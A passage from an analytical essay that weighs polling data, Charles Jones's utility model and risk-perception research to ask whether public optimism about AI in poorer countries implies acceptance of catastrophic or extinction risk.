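Leaving out people who gave no answer changes little. Concern is then 37% in the high-income group and 34% in the middle-income group, and excitement is 16% and 19%, respectively. These differences of about three points are very small compared with those in the Ipsos headlines.

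Concern varies far more within each group than between them. Among high-income countries, it runs from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. Among middle-income countries, it runs from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil. Four English-speaking countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain, have a median of 47% and account for about half of the small difference between the groups. The median for the other high-income countries is 33.5%, only 2.5 points above the middle-income figure. Swedes, Germans and Japanese were about as concerned as Kenyans and South Africans.

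The general claim that poorer countries are enthusiastic about AI and rich ones fearful holds up poorly when the samples improve, but some narrower differences hold up much better. In poll after poll, Indians and Nigerians are less negative about AI than Americans and Canadians, whether the pollster asks about excitement, concern or, as GZERO Media reports, whether AI will make society better or worse. An older Pew Research Center report had already found that majorities in most of the Asian publics surveyed called AI a good thing for society, so this was not only a reaction to chatbots.

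Pew's 2026 survey covered more middle-income countries, and the difference in concern between rich and poor countries may well be larger in that survey, as the title of its chapter implies. But low concern in the added countries doesn't always mean enthusiasm. If АПН's summary is right, only 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly excited about AI, and fewer still were mainly concerned, so at least four in five felt both equally or gave no answer.

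## Whether optimism about AI implies acceptance of catastrophe risk

Even if better polls proved that Indians like AI more than Americans do, that would not settle whether Indians are more willing to accept a risk of catastrophe. Inferring that a person who likes AI products would accept a small chance of losing everything requires further assumptions about how much she would gain and how she feels about dangers that strangers impose on her.

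### What a favourable answer rules out

Suppose a person puts AI's ordinary benefits at $B$, its ordinary drawbacks (scams, lost jobs) at $H$ and the loss from a catastrophe at $L$, all in the same units. If she never thinks about catastrophe, she will tell a pollster that the benefits are greater whenever $B$ exceeds $H$. But she would accept a probability $p$ of catastrophe only if $B - H$ is at least $pL$, so her acceptable-risk threshold is

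$$p^* = \frac{B-H}{L}$$

A favourable answer shows only that the respondent's threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe she would accept in exchange for AI's benefits, is above zero. A Thai accountant who finds AI mildly useful might have a threshold of 0.01%, while a Nigerian mother who expects it to transform her children's lives might have one of 10%. Both would tick "agree", but at a 1% risk the accountant would refuse AI and the mother would accept it. If a respondent has already allowed for some chance of catastrophe, her answer also shows that her threshold is above the probability she had in mind, but pollsters don't ask what that probability was.

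Unfavourable answers are more informative, because someone who thinks AI's ordinary drawbacks already outweigh its benefits has no reason to accept an extra danger. In principle, then, these polls could refute widespread acceptance of catastrophe risk, even though they can't establish it. Only half of people in emerging economies told Gillespie and colleagues that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. That suggests a limit on acceptance, but not a firm one, because a person may dislike today's chatbots and still hope that later systems will cure cancer.

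More detailed questionnaires also fail to measure how people weigh catastrophe risk. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, measured perceived benefits with six items about convenience, efficiency at work and lower costs. Its eight items on perceived risks covered concerns such as job losses, privacy and biased algorithms. The difference between a respondent's two scores would not show how that person would weigh human extinction.

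People who approve of one everyday use of AI don't reliably approve of another. Ipsos describes affluent Indian internet users as comfortable with AI where the benefits are tangible, but more cautious when it generates news or influences political opinion. If approval weakens even for these uses, it is unlikely to extend to accepting a risk of catastrophe.

Another problem is that $B$ should include only the benefits that depend on taking the risk, and many of the things people like about AI don't. Today's translation apps, for example, would still work if companies stopped building more powerful systems.

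### A formula for the threshold

Economists have tried to put numbers on this trade-off. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers when a society should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He represents a person's well-being by a utility function

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is yearly consumption, with the American average (about $40,000) as 1. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. The constant $\bar{u}$ is there because the other term is negative when $\gamma$ is above 1, and without the constant even a comfortable life would count as worse than death.

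To find the constant, Jones uses a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. In the model, the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption is

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, this equals $\bar{u}c - 1$. It has to equal 6 when $c$ is 1, so $\bar{u}$ is 7 and the utility function is $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$.

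Now give someone a choice. She can carry on as she is, with utility $u(c)$. Or she can have AI, which permanently raises her consumption by a proportion $g$ but kills everyone with probability $p$. Since death counts as zero, AI is worth the risk to her if

$$(1-p)\,u\big((1+g)c\big) \ge u(c)$$

and the highest risk she would accept is therefore

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{u(c)}{u\big((1+g)c\big)}$$

If an average American's consumption doubles, her utility rises from 6 to 6.5, and she would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 7.7%. For someone who consumes a fifth as much, about $8,000 a year, a doubling raises utility from 2 to 4.5, and she would accept a risk of up to 56%. Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and low-income Americans, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

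But the poorer person's threshold depends on how much her own living standards rise. If her consumption rises by 10%, her threshold falls to 18.5%. If it rises by 2%, her threshold falls to 4.7%, less than the American would accept for a doubling of consumption. If she gains nothing, her threshold is zero, however poor she is.

On these assumptions, a 3.4% rise in consumption would make the poorer person as tolerant of risk as the American whose consumption doubles. If the IMF's 4% gain for sub-Saharan Africa reached her in full, she would accept an 8.8% risk. So even if the gains go mainly to rich countries, as those who predict refusal say, poor people might still accept more risk than rich people. But this conclusion depends heavily on how the model values a poor person's life.

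### The value of a poor person's life

For a person who consumes a fifth as much as the average American, $v(c)$ is 0.4, so the model assumes that she values a year of her life at 0.4 times her yearly consumption, or about $3,200. The figure for the average American, who consumes five times as much, is 75 times as high. The low estimate comes from the shape of the curve, which Jones fitted to American data at a single point, and not from asking poor people how they value their lives.

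Jones mentions a reason to doubt any value of $v(c)$ below 1. A person should be willing to give up at least a year's consumption for a year of life, since without the year she wouldn't have the consumption either. With $\gamma = 2$, $v(c)$ is below 1 when consumption is below about $11,400 a year, so the 56% figure comes from the range where the model is doubtful.

Economists have estimated how much people in different countries will pay for safety, or how much they demand to do dangerous work. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman concluded in 2017 that outside the United States, the value people place on avoiding death rises roughly in proportion to income. If so, a year of life is worth about the same multiple of consumption to rich and poor people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly assumes that a healthy year is worth 2 natural-log points of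 income to everyone today, whatever they earn.

Jones also tries a less sharply curved utility function, which rises with the logarithm of consumption ($\gamma = 1$, which makes the constant 6). The table shows the result of the threshold formula under each of the three assumptions.

| Gain in consumption | γ = 2, US average | γ = 2, one-fifth of US average | Log utility, US average | Log utility, one-fifth of US average | Same value of life at every income |
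|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 7.7% | 56% | 10.4% | 13.6% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

For a doubling of income, the poorer person would accept about seven times as much risk as the American on the first assumption, 1.3 times as much on the second, and exactly as much on the third. The idea that poverty makes people much more tolerant of catastrophe therefore comes mostly from choosing $\gamma = 2$. The limited evidence on what people pay for safety fits the last column better. This means poor people would have no special reason to accept more risk than anyone else, though a one-in-four risk is still enormous for a doubling of income.

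The choice of utility function matters just as much for Jones's own question. He supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year while carrying a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a number he says he made up for illustration. With log utility, society should keep using AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With $\gamma = 2$, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should stop immediately in both cases.

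*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar model, warns of a deeper problem with using $\gamma$ to calculate how much extinction risk humanity would accept. Economists choose $\gamma$ mainly to describe how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and there's no obvious reason why that preference should also determine their tolerance for extinction risk.

The model gives implausible results at very low consumption. Below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, $7 - 1/c$ is negative, which implies that the person would be better off dead. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed nations. At the living standard of those nations, utility is −43. Doubling consumption raises it to −18, and the threshold formula gives a meaningless −139%. The original inequality then holds for every value of $p$, which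 would mean that such a person accepts certain extinction.

No one should believe that about villagers in Malawi. The problem also extends beyond a few of the poorest places. The World Bank estimated in 2024 that 44% of the world's people lived on less than $6.85 a day, about $2,500 a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids negative utility by assuming that consumption never falls low enough to produce it. That is reasonable in a model of the whole world economy, but it doesn't help us work out what the poorer half of the non-developer majority would accept.

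### Waiting, longer lives and descendants

The formula compares having AI now with never having it. A more realistic alternative is to wait until researchers can make it safe. Suppose a person has 40 years to live and AI would double her consumption, either now with some risk or in ten years with none. If she waits, she loses only ten years of the higher consumption. With $\gamma = 2$ and no discounting, the poorer person's threshold falls from 56% to 14%, and the average American's from 7.7% to 1.9%. A campaigner for a temporary ban and an opponent who thinks the ban would be permanent could therefore agree on everything in the model and still disagree about how much risk people would accept.

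Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk. Jones points out that extra years of life are in the same units as the risk of dying and don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. In a fuller version of his model with $\gamma = 2$, AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If it also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. Infinite consumption without longer lives would raise the limit only to 7.1%.

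Longer life may be a better argument for acceptance in poor countries than higher income, because it doesn't rely on the doubtful part of the curve. Someone whose remaining life became 10% longer would accept a 9.1% risk for that alone, rich or poor. Life expectancy is roughly 30 years lower in Nigeria than in Japan, so Nigerians have more years to gain. But they could gain many of those years without frontier AI, because the years are lost to malaria, infections and dangerous births, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat.

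Caring about descendants can raise or lower the threshold. In Jones's simplest model it makes no difference, since each future person gains from AI and loses from extinction in the same proportions as people today. But many people also want their family or their people to continue, whether or not their descendants get richer. If a person adds a fixed value $D$ for that, her threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{u\big((1+g)c\big)-u(c)}{u\big((1+g)c\big)+D}$$

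If $D$ equals each person's present utility, the threshold for a doubling with $\gamma = 2$ falls from 7.7% to 4.0% for the American and from 56% to 38% for the poorer person.

When Jones gives more weight to the future, the highest extinction risk his model accepts in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because later generations would have become rich anyway and extinction would deprive them of that wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Hardly anyone answering a poll reasons this way. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, but he acknowledges that many people would instinctively consider the extinction risk worse. That instinct would make people more cautious than his figures suggest.

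### Voluntary risk and dread

These models don't account for who decides to take the risk, which seems to matter a great deal in real life. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from various activities with estimates of their monetary benefits. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about a thousand times greater from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things they can't avoid, such as the electricity supply.

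Using a chatbot is voluntary, but an AI catastrophe would also kill a woman in Jakarta who never uses one. If Starr's factor applied to her, and she would accept a 10% risk from a danger she had chosen, she would accept only a 0.01% risk from one that an American company chose for her. The Thai accountant and the Nigerian mother could then be equally enthusiastic about AI but have very different thresholds.

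Starr also found that the risk people tolerate rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so someone who expects twice the benefit from a technology would tolerate about eight times the risk. If this held for AI, even moderate differences in optimism between countries would imply large differences in how much risk people accept.

Neither number deserves much confidence here. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) explains that researchers can study what risks people accept either by surveying them or by analysing recorded statistics. Starr used statistics, which show the risks people tolerate, including people who had no say. This method would count Kenyans as already accepting the risk from frontier AI because companies are building it and Kenyans haven't stopped them, which would hardly satisfy people who object to the lack of consent.

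The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues used surveys instead. In a study published in 1978, members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They too tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but they also cared whether a danger was familiar and controllable. In later work Slovic grouped several such features as "dread". A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many people at once, and those who bear the risk aren't those who benefit. Nuclear power scored very high, and people wanted much stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded.

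Slovic's group suspected that voluntariness might matter mainly because involuntary risks also tend to be catastrophic and unfair. The distinction matters little for AI, since an AI catastrophe would also be involuntary and unfair. The word "AI" in a poll therefore covers both products such as homework chatbots, which people have little reason to dread, and a possible disaster with nearly every feature that Slovic's participants disliked.

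Later researchers found broadly similar patterns in Hungary, Hong Kong and Japan, so dread isn't only an American reaction. How strongly it would affect people's judgement of AI in India or Nigeria is unknown, but it would almost certainly lower the thresholds derived from income alone.

### Liking a technology and judging it safe

The affect heuristic is the main psychological reason to infer acceptance from optimism. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the opposite, even though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people base both ratings on their general feeling about the technology. If that is right, a Nigerian who likes AI will probably also think a catastrophe unlikely, and she won't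 object to a danger she considers tiny.

In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Some could take as long as they wanted, while others had about five seconds for each rating. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings, averaged over the 23 items, was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. People apparently rely more on their general feeling about something when they have little time to think.

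The second experiment tested whether the feeling causes the ratings. At the University of Oregon, 213 students read short texts that covered only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained no information about benefits.

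The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

The heuristic is fairly good evidence of how AI enthusiasts would answer a quick question about whether the technology is dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how much risk they would accept. A person can be content with a risk because she thinks it is tiny or because the reward is worth it, and liking AI mostly affects how large she thinks the risk is. An enthusiast who would accept at most a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would turn against AI if she came to put the chance at 5%, even if she still enjoyed using it.

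Questions about accepting catastrophe risk give a probability, which leaves less room for a respondent's liking for AI to shape her estimate. But not everyone believes the stated probability. An enthusiast who hears "5%" may privately reduce it to almost nothing, and a pollster would then record her as accepting a risk that she doesn't think exists. Her answer might still predict how she would vote, but it would be poor evidence that she consents to the risk.

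### Hope and worry in the same people

India is among the countries most excited about AI, but at least 42% of the Ipsos sample there agreed both that AI products excite them and that they make them nervous. This suggests that liking AI doesn't simply make people think it is safe.

Many workers in several countries that are enthusiastic about AI also think it could replace their jobs. Ipsos found that 64% of workers in Thailand, 60% in Malaysia and 58% in India think AI could replace their current job within five years, the highest shares in the survey. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) similarly reports that about two-thirds of adult internet users in India and South Korea felt that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in China and the United States.

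In Thailand, 80% of employed people told Ipsos that AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with a global average of 62%. In addition, 64% of Thai workers thought that AI could take their job. Since the two Thai shares add up to 144%, at least 44% of Thai workers must have said both.

People's tolerance for the risk of job loss is only weak evidence that they would tolerate a risk of extinction, because extinction allows no recovery. Someone who loses a job can look for another one, and may think a growing economy will provide it.

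To find out whether optimists worry less about catastrophe, researchers need to compare each respondent's optimism with their worry, and few have done so outside rich countries. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) examined attitudes to ChatGPT using 472 usable responses from Serbia. People with negative attitudes to AI were more likely to see ChatGPT as an existential threat, while those with supportive views were more likely to see it as a good assistant or learning tool. The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, though fear of ChatGPT isn't quite the same as fear of a much more powerful system.

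Some surveys ask about catastrophe but combine the answers with those to other questions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked Americans how much they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, but averaged the answers with those to three statements about harm to themselves, to people in the United States and to future generations. Someone who fears only for their privacy could therefore get the same score as someone who expects human extinction. The extinction item also measures how likely respondents think extinction is, not how much risk of it they would accept.

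The most relevant comparison between an enthusiastic country and a more sceptical one comes from a very small study. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares how 60 people from China and 52 from Germany judged imagined developments, ranging from AI raising living standards to AI destroying humanity. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the Chinese participants valued these developments at about +20% on average and the Germans at −12%. Yet the two groups had almost identical scores (4.34 and 4.32) on a standard questionnaire about positive attitudes to AI, so general attitudes may be a poor guide to views of particular futures.

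Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risks and benefits contributed to these valuations. Risk had more weight for the Chinese participants (a coefficient of −0.46) than for the Germans (−0.34), and benefits had less (0.48, compared with 0.72). So the more optimistic group was, if anything, more sensitive to risk. But the researchers recruited their friends and contacts, and acquaintances of those people, most of them young and well educated. Each participant saw only 15 of the 71 developments, so a typical development had about a dozen ratings from each country. Given these limits, and because China also builds frontier AI, the result is mainly a reason to run a more rigorous study in India or Nigeria.

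People's general attitudes to AI are related to the policies they want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between possible sets of AI rules. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity favoured safety over innovation by a substantially larger margin than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. Optimism therefore probably has some connection with acceptance of catastrophe risk.

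No study appears to have measured the correlation between optimism about AI and low concern about extinction in several lower-income countries. Even a strong correlation would not show how high a risk of extinction people would accept, since pollsters can learn that only by stating a probability in the question.

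## What people say when asked about AI catastrophe directly

In August 2024, the British communications firm Portland surveyed 10,659 people in South Africa, Brazil, India, Indonesia and the United States about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The Elders, a group founded by Nelson Mandela and made up of former heads of state and other public figures, commissioned the survey. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60% of respondents saw AI as a significant threat and 65% supported more international governance of it.

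The Elders give the AI results only for all five countries together, but we can work out a minimum for the four that build no frontier AI. Each country supplied about a fifth of the sample. Even if every American respondent called AI a significant threat, about half of the others must have done so for the total to reach 60%. Likewise, at least 56% of respondents outside the US supported more international governance. Americans were surely not unanimous, so the true figures are probably higher.

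A "significant threat" could mean much less than a catastrophe. In the same survey, 81% worried about losing jobs to automation and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI. Some of the 60% may have had human extinction in mind, but others were probably thinking of unemployment or fraud. In addition, 29% of respondents said they knew little or nothing about AI risks.

Acquiescence probably inflates the 60% figure for AI, because it is easy to agree that something on a list of threats is threatening. But it would also inflate the figures for climate change (76%) and pandemics (71%), so respondents do seem to worry less about AI than about those two. The Elders, who campaign for governments to act on all four threats, have an interest in finding concern, but no obvious interest in finding more concern about climate change than about AI.

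### Fear of AI taking control

In Public First's 2026 poll of 15 countries, slightly more than a third of people included AI development among their main worries for the next five years, according to GZERO Media. More people chose it than immigration, energy security or rivalry between great powers. Many said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety.

Asking people to choose a few concerns from a list leaves little room for acquiescence, because they can't choose everything, but it makes countries harder to compare. A Nigerian who fears losing control of AI as much as a Canadian does may still leave it out of her top concerns because inflation and violence are more urgent. GZERO Media also gives only a combined figure for all 15 countries on the fear of AI taking control. It is therefore unclear whether Nigerians, who were the most hopeful about AI's effect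 on society, fear loss of control any less than Canadians, who were among the least hopeful.

The Global Dialogues are regular online surveys about AI run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help govern technology. Each survey includes about a thousand people across roughly 70 countries. That averages about 14 people per country, so the surveys are better suited to estimating world opinion than to comparing countries.

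### Whether optimistic countries worry less

The research and consulting firm GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025. Respondents rated the seriousness of several possible global problems, including the dangers of artificial intelligence. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share of Gen Z respondents (roughly, those under 30) in each country who rated the dangers of AI "very serious", the strongest answer.

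If liking AI made people worry less about its dangers, this share should be lower in countries where people like AI more. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin 2026) lets us test this with data from the American polling firm Morning Consult on net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. Net trust is the share of adults who trust ChatGPT to do the right thing minus the share who don't.

| Country | Gen Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" | Net trust in ChatGPT, all adults |
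|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 28% | +80 |
| India | 40% | +73 |
| Vietnam | 19% | +60 |
| Brazil | 23% | +56 |
| Indonesia | 39% | +55 |
| South Africa | 39% | +50 |
| Thailand | 12% | +46 |
| Italy | 13% | +21 |
| Japan | 12% | +21 |
| France | 18% | +20 |
| United States | 40% | +18 |
| Australia | 34% | +7 |
| Canada | 27% | +3 |

Across the 26 countries in both datasets, the correlation between the two columns is about +0.25. With so few countries this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that enthusiastic countries worry less. The Google poll described earlier gives a similar result. Across the 11 countries listed from it, the correlation between leaning towards excitement and calling AI's dangers very serious is about +0.13.

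The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia combine low trust with fairly high concern. Without them, the correlation rises to about +0.55 across the other 22 countries, where more trust in ChatGPT goes with more concern about AI's dangers. This is weak evidence, because leaving out exceptions after looking at the data makes almost any pattern look stronger. But it fits the earlier sign that the English-speaking countries are unusual even within the West. Young people in Sweden, the Netherlands and Italy are much less likely than young Indians or Indonesians to call AI's dangers very serious.

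GlobeScan's figures have several weaknesses for this purpose. It surveyed about 970 people per country, so if a quarter of them were Gen Z, the margin of error for that group is up to about six points. That is too large to distinguish Indonesia from Australia, but small enough to distinguish India from Japan. Counting only the strongest answer also lowers the figures for countries where people avoid extreme answers, which could partly explain the low figures for Japan and China. Finally, people who call every global problem very serious will say the same about AI. GlobeScan could correct for this by subtracting each respondent's average rating of the other problems from their rating of AI.

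The dangers of AI also include many things besides catastrophe. GlobeScan, which advises employers, interprets the results mainly in terms of jobs and economic prospects. A young Indian who expects AI to take the entry-level jobs in her city could answer "very serious" without having thought about extinction. So these figures suggest that people in optimistic countries are often as worried as people elsewhere about AI's dangers in general, but not that they are equally worried about a catastrophe.

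### Six Western countries on the destruction of humanity

In September 2026 POLITICO published a poll that asked people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az (*Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, 2026), between 55% and 65% of people in each country called the risk almost inevitable, substantial or moderate. On average, 12% chose "almost inevitable" and about 26% chose "moderate". Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

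The poll also found that between 45% and 51% of respondents, depending on the country, said AI development had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks. Even in these six wealthy countries, and after pollsters had mentioned the danger, between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models because of the benefits they could bring.

Comparing the two questions shows that some people worry about AI without asking for it to be slowed down. In every country, at least 55% of people saw a moderate risk or worse but at most 51% wanted a slowdown, so at least 4% saw such a risk and did not ask for a slowdown. The real share could be much larger, because some people who think the risk is tiny may want a slowdown for other reasons, such as jobs.

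It is hard to tell how much risk these people accept, because "moderate" isn't defined as a number. One respondent might use it for a 1% chance that AI destroys humanity and another for a 30% chance, so people who gave the same answer might range from happy to accept the risk to appalled by it.

Translation adds another difficulty. Vesti.az says that respondents wanted to slow development down, while the Ukrainian site Irta-fax, in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), says that about half wanted to suspend it. Slowing and suspending development are different policies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

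The poll also came soon after AI developers' own warnings made headlines. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger also said the company had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Respondents who had seen that news may have been repeating a recent impression rather than a long-held view.

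### How wording changes the answer

The United States has by far the most polls on extinction, and their results depend heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Four months earlier, Morning Consult found only 20% agreeing that AI companies' products pose a real risk of ending human civilisation.

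The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives a figure close to Quinnipiac's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an older poll, in which YouGov asked 1,001 voters about a statement that many AI researchers and company leaders signed in 2023. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours stricter regulation.

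| Poll of Americans | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | The world should treat extinction risk from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | 70% |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | There is a real risk that AI companies' products will end civilisation | 20% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
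| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | I am concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

News between May and September probably explains some of the difference between 20% and 73%, but the question format must explain a good deal too. Morning Consult offered 16 criticisms of American AI companies, and even the most popular one, about misinformation, got only 39%. The risk to civilisation tied for last with the threat to the economy. The share is lower still when respondents have to think of AI themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

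Questions that name the danger are more relevant than unprompted ones to the claim that most people who don't develop AI would refuse the risk if asked. They measure how people judge the danger once they are thinking about it, whereas unprompted questions measure whether AI comes to mind.

Prompted questions can overstate concern, because asking how worried people are that AI will end humanity implies that it might. In 2023 YouGov changed its method to avoid this. It first asked Americans how likely AI was to end the human race, then asked how concerned they were only if they had not said it was impossible. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, so that AI would not seem to be the only one.

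Agree-disagree items are the most vulnerable to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement, worded identically, compared with 70% of voters. Acquiescence tends to be weaker among well-educated people, which may explain part of the gap, though Harvard students differ from other Americans in many other ways. A pollster using the same statement in India or Nigeria, where fewer people have had much schooling, should expect more acquiescence than among American voters, so high agreement there would be weak evidence of real alarm.

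### Slowdowns, bans and treaties

Questions about policy have an advantage over questions about worry because respondents have to say what should happen. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

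A tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks doesn't explain these answers well. The question about speed offered three answers, and respondents did not call every goal important. Only about half said promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China. But protecting workers was about as popular as keeping AI under control, so some of those who called development too fast may have been thinking of their own jobs.

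Opposition to superintelligence is also widespread in the United States. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building it. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban and may have chosen favourable wording, had earlier found 64% in favour of waiting until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. The other American polls point the same way, including those by pollsters with no stake in a ban. Europeans seem to want something milder. The polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, and Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes more demand for rules than for bans, and many neutral answers.

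The largest gap in the evidence is that all of these policy polls come from Western countries, and none includes India, Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. People there may answer differently because they may have different motives. In the POLITICO poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted a slowdown, while 40% thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if that meant extra risk. Nigeria has no lead over China to defend, so that argument for accepting the risk would mean little to Nigerians.

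The Elders' survey is a partial substitute because it asked people in three of those four countries about international governance. Support was 65% for AI, lower than for a treaty on future pandemics (77%) or total nuclear disarmament (69%). Gillespie and colleagues also found majority support for international AI laws in all 47 countries they surveyed. However, people can support international rules and still want AI to advance as quickly as those rules allow.

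The Elders also report that, in surveys by others, 79% of Chinese respondents and 68% of French ones thought AI development should pause, and 55% of Taiwanese aged 30 or under supported a government moratorium. If the Chinese figure is right, people in the most optimistic country in the Ipsos poll also strongly favour a pause. But The Elders give neither the wording nor the sample, and an agree-disagree question could produce 79% agreement among people who mainly want better regulation. China also isn't part of the non-developer majority.

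### Why extinction moves people so little

The best evidence against widespread alarm about AI comes from researchers who want the public to be more alarmed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) investigated which warnings about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact a politician. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and a co-author works for the campaign agency Blue State.

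On 20 and 21 October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 people from online panels. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children a close second, and existential risk last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

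The method, called maximum difference scaling, rules out acquiescence because respondents can't agree with every message. But it measures only how the messages compare with one another. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages must still pick a least compelling one in every round, and could give the same answers as someone who would ignore all 18. If both pick the message about extinction whenever it appears, it gets the lowest possible score from each of them, even though it would persuade one of them to sign.

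Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction draws little engagement because people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential growth hard to picture and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They didn't test these explanations in the experiment. If the first is right, low engagement is a poor sign of acceptance, because people can avoid thinking about a risk without having decided that it is worth taking.

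The researchers also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. In their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Many people are evidently concerned about AI but rank other problems higher. The Elders' results on nuclear weapons are similar. Only 58% of respondents said these weapons made them feel insecure, but 69% supported getting rid of all of them.

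If AI catastrophe ranks low among the problems people think about, that doesn't show they accept the risk. They may say little about it because they find it unlikely, have never heard of it, or think nothing they do would make a difference. Only the first reason bears on their willingness to accept the risk, and even then they are dismissing the danger rather than agreeing to it.

Low salience counts against the stronger claim that people everywhere already refuse the risk. If most Americans found the risk intolerable, appeals about extinction would presumably do better against appeals about jobs. Governments usually respond to what voters care about most, so a majority that would reject the risk if asked, but never raises the subject, puts little pressure on them.

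### The probability people would accept

None of these surveys states a probability of catastrophe and asks whether respondents would accept it in return for AI's benefits. A few ask respondents for their own estimate, which can be nearly as useful when combined with a question about policy. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes both. Respondents used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate the probability that AI would lead to human extinction in the next decade or two, and said whether the world should accelerate AI progress, maintain it, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

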